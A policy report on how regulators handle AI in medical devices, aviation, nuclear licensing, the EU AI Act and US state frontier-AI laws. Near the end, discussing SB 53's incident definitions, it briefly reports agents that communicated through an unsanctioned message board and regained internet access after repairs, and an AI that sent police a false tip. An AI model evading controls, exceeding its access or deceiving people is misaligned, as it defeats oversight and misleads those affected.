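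FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original can reveal small losses that add up over several updates. Suppose the rules let the detection rate fall by up to two percentage points with each update. After five updates, a device that once found 90% of cases could find only 80%, despite passing every comparison with the previous version.

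Another weakness is that a company can keep submitting versions until one passes. If a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests 20 such versions, each on fresh data, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer would therefore want to see the failed attempts as well as the version that passed.

The last part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. The manufacturer must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. If FDA is not satisfied with the plan, it can authorise the device without the plan.

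### A feeding-tube detector

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems to be in the wrong place, the software moves the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and extend the software to more X-ray machines.

FDA gives no numbers, but suppose the original version finds 85% of misplaced tubes and the new version has to find significantly more. If the new version finds 90% in the test, the manufacturer needs about 140 X-rays of misplaced tubes to rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the true figure is still 85%. If one tube in 50 is misplaced, the manufacturer has to collect about 7,000 X-rays to get that many. It also has to show that the software works equally well on the new machines. It can then update the labelling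 and release the new version without asking FDA again.

In FDA's example, the manufacturer next uses the same X-rays to train the software to recognise a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan did not mention it, so the manufacturer would have to submit a new application. The same applies if it wants to offer patients a device intended for doctors. Even a planned change needs a new application if the manufacturer tests it differently from the way the plan described. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to replace the standard it had promised to judge the results by, so it can no longer make the change under the plan.

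A company has already retrained a device this way. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and the FDA authorised a change plan along with the original product. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for finding the disease and for ruling it out. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was not worse for particular groups of patients.

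A change plan suits software with one task and a measurable result. A frontier developer would struggle to write the plan's list of modifications, because it learns what a new model can do only after training it. But it could promise to test every new version against its predecessor and an older baseline, and to publish the failures.

### Few plans and little evidence about patients

Most manufacturers do not use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University, who found 794 AI devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a change plan, and 72% of those plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for. The researchers could not identify why manufacturers don't use the plans. One likely reason is that a company has to know what it will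 want to change before it has sold the first version. A plan also can't cover most of the changes that would bring in new customers, such as detecting another disease.

A plan also preserves whatever standard of evidence the original device met, and that standard is often low. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nobody properly tested the older product, the newer one may also lack proper testing, as may later devices cleared by comparison with it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026, describes chains of such devices. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Only three had been studied for outcomes such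 as death, illness or return to hospital.

Earlier studies found much the same. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found six with data from randomised trials. The public documents for 95.5% of the devices did not describe the patients' demographics. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that about half the devices had a published clinical performance study when FDA authorised them, while a quarter were explicitly reported to have none.

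This doesn't show that the devices are harmful or useless. FDA sees evidence that the public doesn't, as the PLOS researchers acknowledge, and a tool that only reorders a radiologist's queue may not need a trial that measures deaths. But an accurate tool can fail to help patients, for example if doctors ignore its warnings or if it finds harmless abnormalities that lead to unnecessary treatment. Accuracy tests would not detect either problem.

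AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that the PLOS researchers want studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. Almost three-quarters of existing trials have fewer than 500 patients. Nobody could run a 2,000-patient trial for every software update, so it would be sensible to test outcomes once for the original version and use a change plan to check that later versions are at least as accurate.

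### Devices built on language models

By September 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. None of them used generative AI, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive, though that count depends on what qualifies as using it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that in December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, in which a language model talks to patients while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and is built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). The software only detects and locates abnormalities, so FDA can test it much like older image-reading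 software.

Software that writes whole radiology reports is further from the market. The FDA has given several such products "breakthrough" status, including one in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)), but this status does not authorise them for sale.

FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 to gather opinions, and it changes no policy. The paper grades a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on a rash from poison ivy would rank low, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high, even though both are only information. Telling the user to consult a doctor would not lower the rank. Sending everybody to hospital would not be a safe default either, because FDA would count unnecessary referrals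 as harm.

Nobody can test every possible conversation, so the FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge, safety behaviour and consistency. It might then run in a hospital without doctors seeing its output, or talk to actors playing patients. Riskier products might need a full clinical study. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

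The most disputed idea is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release examines one version under artificial conditions and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring catches failures that no study could predict. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the paper skips the earlier question of how a manufacturer should specify what a product with such varied output is supposed to do.

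How well monitoring works depends on how much is reviewed. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, and doctors review 100 randomly chosen conversations a week. By the rule of three, they need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a week, it will have given about 300 dangerous answers by then. A developer working at Anthropic's 2026 pace would also have released three new versions of the underlying model. FDA raises this problem in its paper too, since the model's supplier, rather than the device maker, may decide when the model changes. A device maker can ask its supplier to keep an old version available, but it can't make the supplier do so forever.

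FDA has started to try the trade on a small scale in a pilot called TEMPO. It may let companies offer a product without the usual authorisation while they collect data on how it performs. Limbic, one of the first four participants, provides therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, and FDA plans to admit up to 40 companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. The results should be more informative than the discussion paper if FDA publishes the failures too.

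The paper had received more than 500 comments by November, with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported grading products by independence and consequences, but warned that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products or drive investment abroad. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. She also worried about ordinary chatbots, which FDA does not regulate even though many people ask them for medical advice. Strict rules for medical products could increase reliance on these chatbots if they leave patients with no regulated alternative.

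### Neural networks in the cockpit

Aviation authorities have been more cautious about software that learns. Under DO-178, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement. They can do this for the code that runs a neural network trained to find the runway in a camera image, but that code only multiplies and adds numbers. What the network recognises depends on millions of values set during training, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular value serves. "Find the runway" is also not a requirement in the usual sense, because nobody can write down what every runway looks like in rain, at dusk or under snow. The training images replace much of the written specification, so somebody has to check them.

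In Europe, EASA calls its approach learning assurance, which means systematic work to find and correct errors in how a model learns. Under its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, engineers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data covers them. They then train the model, test it on data not used in training, and check how it performs on unusual or damaged input. They test it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs.

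How much of this EASA expects depends partly on the AI's authority. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, for example by highlighting the runway on a screen. At Level 2 a person and the AI share the work, and the AI may carry out some actions under the person's supervision. Level 3 systems act largely on their own, and the 2024 paper gives no detailed guidance for them. The grading helps because no test can show that a runway detector fails less than once in a billion hours, but an occasional error matters much less if the pilot can also see the runway.

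The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops learning before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to start with learned AI. EASA's guidance likewise assumes that engineers freeze the model before approval. If they retrain it later, they have changed the design and must show again that it is safe. The FAA also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and operate a system remain responsible for it.

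The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to develop detailed methods. Its planned standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, would do for learned functions roughly what DO-178 does for ordinary software. The committee limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, which leaves out chatbots. It was still working on the text in 2025. In November of that year EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover Levels 1 and 2.

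Neither authority had by then certified a neural network to control an airliner. Airbus had shown in 2020, after more than 500 test flights, that a test aircraft could taxi, take off and land using image recognition. About 450 of those flights were used to collect video. Such a demonstration shows that the technology can work, but certification requires evidence about its rare failures.

Researchers have made some progress on such evidence for small networks. Engineers developing a collision-avoidance system for drones compressed a table of about two gigabytes into a set of neural networks, each with only five inputs and a few hundred artificial neurons. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks had several desired safety properties, and found an input for which another property failed. Nobody can yet do the same for a large network that interprets camera images,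 let alone a frontier model, so freezing such a model makes it easier to test, but engineers still do not understand it.

### Using AI to license reactors faster

AI also creates pressure to change the nuclear approval process itself, because AI companies need electricity for data centres and some want it from reactors. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. Another order that day promoted nuclear power for AI data centres at government sites.

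AI companies have also offered to help with the paperwork. In July 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that assembles the engineering and safety reports for a licence application from existing documents. Its developers say it drafts the text, and people check and correct it.

Two safety engineers, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, criticise these plans in *Fission for Algorithms*, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2025. They argue that licensing involves more than producing documents, because engineers who write a safety analysis have to think through how the plant could fail and may change the design as a result. If a language model writes the analysis, the document may look complete even though nobody has done this thinking. Language models also make plausible mistakes, which reviewers easily miss once they trust the tool. Guerra and Khlaaf also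 object to using an AI race to justify loosening radiation standards and weakening the regulator's independence.

Supporters reply that much of an application is repetitive, that human authors make mistakes too, and that the applicant remains responsible for every page. They add that delay also does harm, because fossil-fuel plants pollute the air while reactors await approval. A tool that searches old records or checks whether two chapters give the same pressure for the same pipe could even make an application safer. The Diablo Canyon plant in California began introducing an AI system for searching its documents in 2024.

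The objection is much stronger for the safety analysis itself. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case failed because the people who wrote it treated it as paperwork, and a tool that produces such paperwork with little effort makes the same failure easier. Human checking only partly solves this. Suppose an application contains 20,000 technical statements and the tool gets one in 1,000 wrong, which makes 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of them leave two in the document, but tired or hurried reviewers who catch half leave ten. An 18-month deadline makes hurried reviews more likely.

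Faster licensing may also save less time than its supporters hope. At the Vogtle plant, most of the time passed after the regulator issued the licence, so an 18-month review would have shortened the whole period by only about a sixth. For small factory-built reactors, the saving would be a larger share of the total if companies can build them as quickly as they expect. But these are new designs with little operating history, so their safety analyses need more original thought, and a language model has fewer sound examples to copy.

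## The European Union's AI Act: law that depends on technical standards

In Europe, the maker of an AI medical device will also have to comply with the AI Act, a general law whose strictest rules cover uses as different as surgery, exam marking and recruitment. Legislators could not write technical rules for all these uses in one statute, so they used a method the EU has applied for decades to products such as toys and lifts. They set out what a safe product must achieve (the "essential requirements") and left private standards bodies to work out how to achieve it.

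The European Commission first asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, Europe's three recognised standards bodies, to write a standard, which their expert committees draft. The Commission then reviews the text and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it told the European Ombudsman. Publication creates a "presumption of conformity", as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls it, so authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show for itself that it meets the law. Aircraft makers have similar freedom under DO-178.

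### A hiring tool and a triage tool

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use. Articles 9 to 15 require a company selling such software to identify and reduce risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and have the software keep logs. The company must also give employers instructions, let a person overrule the software, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures to ensure the company does all this every time.

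The Act gives no figure for how accurate or fair the program has to be. If the program shortlists 30% of qualified men and 24% of equally qualified women, the company can't look up whether that gap is too large. The company may not notice the gap, since it would need about 860 qualified applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting it. A good standard could specify which groups to compare, how many people to test and which differences need an explanation. Without one, the company has to choose its own test and hope the authorities accept it.

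The company then assesses its own compliance, declares that the program conforms and puts it on sale, much as an American carmaker certifies its own cars. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. After release, the company must monitor the hiring tool and report serious incidents. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but if the program keeps learning in use, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that no authority approves the plan for a hiring tool.

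If a program that decides which emergency patients to treat first is a medical device, its maker instead follows the medical-device procedure, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. For riskier devices, this involves a notified body, an outside organisation that governments authorise to check products. Few notified bodies have experience with AI, so those that already check medical devices may also assess the AI requirements, under certain conditions. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for authorisation under the AI Act.

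### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the same model can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem and correct a program. Legislators had to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, points out that they could do this only because they had not yet adopted the Act. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the new law would not have covered it.

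The standards took longer than the law. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, the Commission requested them in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply, so companies would have had no time to use the standards even if they had been finished on time. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The cybersecurity standard reached public consultation in May 2026, eight months behind schedule, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists it for publication in January 2027.

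Other preparations were late too. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in June 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had named a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to postpone the high-risk duties and simplify others. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators fast-tracked it to take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time.

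| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
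| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The Act's high-risk rules for hiring tools are delayed by 16 months. Until they apply, makers do not have to test their tools for bias under those rules, but applicants rejected by a biased tool can still rely on discrimination and data-protection law.

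Some tools will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that program to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The EU often makes such exceptions for existing products, which spares companies from redesigning them. But for software, this exception rewards neglect, because a company that retrains its program to remove a bias might then have to meet all the duties.

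The first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that follows it will have procedures for testing a hiring tool, but there is still no harmonised standard for how large a gap between men's and women's results is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it announces that "this standard changes everything".

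### What can change without a new law

For general-purpose models, the EU used a Code of Practice, which was faster to produce than a standard. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers and others, and finished it in July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, so they have less protection if the Commission disagrees.

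The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Commission's list of such risks, quoted in Fortune, includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter adopts several practices from older industries. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme separates responsibilities in a similar way, but assigning the four roles does not by itself give anyone the veto that SUBSAFE's engineers have.

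The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, above it.

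This threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, they become three times as efficient, so after two such years a model just under the threshold could do what once took nine times as much computing. A dangerous model can therefore fall below the threshold. Second, developers use more computing every year, so fairly ordinary models can exceed it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has other evidence of systemic risk.

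The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period to six. The Omnibus left the threshold at 10²⁵.

Regulatory sandboxes are meant to help regulators learn before a product goes on sale. A company agrees on a plan with an authority and tests its system for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with real users. Under the Omnibus, countries got an extra year to set up the sandboxes, so the maker of a hiring tool may get access only four months before its duties begin. That leaves little time to change the product or the rules.

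The Act also requires the Commission to review the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year, and most other parts every four years. The clearest response to a new harm so far is the ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people. Legislators had to add it through the Omnibus because the Commission cannot create a ban on its own.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation until its powers began in August 2026. Earlier that year, the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the EU access to one of its new models, while Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson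 said that once the AI Office's powers began, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's sale or fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) and the report by 高.

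The Hugging Face break-in had just shown how much the EU depended on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. But according to Foo (2026), Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. If the officials are right, the duty to report worked, but the Commission still learned only what the companies had found and chose to describe.

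On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it information that companies would not volunteer.

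In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further, with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They objected that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing a developer used.

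The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. If the unit did nothing else, it could complete nearly 60 studies of that size a year, or fewer than two for each company that received a request. That would be enough to examine the few leading developers closely, but not every new model from every one of those companies.

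The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would usually supervise a similar tool from a company that used another company's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

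### The case for automatic triggers

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the Act provides ways to detect change but no good way to respond to it. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), he scored eight recent EU digital laws on 14 criteria. About three-quarters required some data collection on their effects, but only two required machine-readable reports. Under all eight, only the Commission could start a revision.

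Under Article 112(10) of the AI Act, the Commission must propose changes "if necessary", taking account of new technology and effects on health, among other things. The Commission decides for itself what is necessary, but Schrepel goes too far in describing this duty as a mere option. Article 7(3) also allows the Commission to remove uses from the high-risk list under certain conditions, contrary to his claim that it can only add them.

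Schrepel would keep basic principles in the law and move details such as computing thresholds into rules that are easier to change. Regulators would receive data continuously, and national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could start a review when a measure passed a set level. His Regulatory Review article *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* suggests the number of reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs as measures. Evidence could then lead to a different law without anyone first having to persuade the Commission to look at it.

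The Omnibus supports part of his argument. The EU needed a full legislative procedure just to move some dates. Eight months is fast for European legislation, but companies still did not know until the last weeks whether the high-risk rules would apply in August. But his remedy would not have solved the problem ChatGPT created. A trigger can react only to something people have already decided to measure, and no count of faulty hiring tools would have shown that the Act needed a chapter on general-purpose models. Triggers are more useful for a number such as 10²⁵, where legislators already know what might have to change.

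### Certainty, democratic control and gaming

Schrepel admits that a law which changes too easily threatens legal certainty, because companies can't prepare for rules they can't predict. Tekla Emborg, who argued for broad delegated powers in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), replies that Europe's large public investment in AI outweighs this concern. This reply is weak because a company that receives a subsidy still doesn't know which test its product must pass next year. A better reply is that companies can predict a published trigger more easily than a decision left to the Commission, provided they have time to adapt after the trigger is reached.

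The Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes. Companies whose experts help write the standards could then have postponed their own duties by working slowly. Parliament and the Council replaced that link with the fixed dates now in force. Companies can plan around a date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same problem in December 2027.

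Emborg also considers the objection that quick changes by the Commission would weaken democratic control. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act or withdraw the Commission's power to adopt them, so they keep final control. Still, a right to object is weaker than a vote, especially on a technical change that few members have time to study. That right is probably enough for a computing threshold, but a new ban affects people's rights and deserves a full debate.

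Triggers based on incident reports could also cause false alarms. Suppose the Commission had to propose a change whenever it received more than 50 serious reports about hiring tools in six months, when the usual number is 40. Chance alone would push the number over 50 in about one period out of 20, so the risk of at least one false alarm in five years would be about 40%. If employers used the tools twice as much, reports would double even if no tool had become worse. Regulators would do better to count incidents per million applications, much as Waymo counts crashes per mile.

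Companies could also influence the result. If they reported only 60% of incidents, more than 83 would have to happen before the trigger worked. If a trigger were based on compliance costs, small companies would benefit from exaggerating them. Both errors would favour weaker rules. Regulators could correct for this with random inspections and complaints from applicants, but the trigger would then need more staff and would no longer be very automatic.

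### Standards written by the companies they cover

The Act's dependence on standards creates another conflict of interest. The people who know most about testing AI often work for companies that sell it, and those companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers are pushing for industry-led safety standards, and names Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Industry experts also help write aviation standards, with mostly good results, but decades of accident investigations showed aircraft makers which rules were too weak. A lax AI standard could go unnoticed for longer. It would also protect companies legally, because authorities would have to presume that anyone who followed it had met the requirements.

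The Commission's review before publication is the main safeguard. The European Ombudsman investigated whether this process is open and inclusive enough, and on 27 November 2026 its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness. That would make it easier for consumer groups and trade unions to object to a weak fairness test before it became the legal benchmark. But every additional comment takes time to answer, and the standards are already late. When CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the six most delayed drafts, they gave the work to a small group of experts who were already involved.

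## Transparency laws and voluntary commitments in the United States and Britain

American states have avoided Europe's long wait for standards by letting each AI developer write its own. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Unlike ordinary goal-setting rules, these laws largely let the company choose the goal as well as the method, but the state can punish it for failing to follow its framework. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

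### Three nearly identical laws

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

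| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

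All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). By the usual estimate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. New York exempts universities doing academic research, according to KPMG (2026). In California, a smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks.

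SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain what they do.

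When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. A system card is enough if it contains this information. The developer also sends the state a separate, confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois imposes similar duties, and an earlier version of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have required the published summaries to be machine-readable. Schrepel found that this was one of the features missing from most EU digital laws.

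*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. With Astra, for example, OpenAI had to work out in August 2026 what safeguards a Critical model needed, which no legislator could have specified a year earlier. SB 53 did not need amending to cover this, because it already required the company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

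The computing threshold is the part most likely to become outdated. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that depend on the threshold. Only the legislature can change them, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

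- somebody steals or alters model weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

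This definition probably does not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if its agents had deceived the company. The agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and got back onto the internet after staff had made repairs. A prosecutor might call that deception, but OpenAI could reply that the agents evaded its controls without deceiving anybody. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so the two sides would also argue about the purpose of the cybersecurity tests. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is more clearly excluded, because it misled the police rather than Anthropic and hurt nobody.

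The law therefore excludes most near misses, which aviation's reporting system was designed to collect. A broader definition would produce more reports of little interest, and a small state office might struggle to read them. But the office could sort minor reports by computer, and it could learn from reports it would otherwise never get.

The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. Illinois allows 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, confirms that the signed law kept this deadline. A shorter deadline helps when a company knows about an incident but hesitates to report it. It would have made no difference to the Claude intrusions that began in April, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them until July.

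### The first year in California

On 10 November 2026, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer and other researchers to putting SB 53 into practice. It calls the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma", which SB 53 is meant to ease by producing evidence for later laws. In the year after the law passed, dangers that had been hypothetical were documented.

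The Carnegie group calls the law "a critical first step" and thinks California still needs to strengthen the organisations that test models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much also depends on early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports officials should deal with first. One of the group's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

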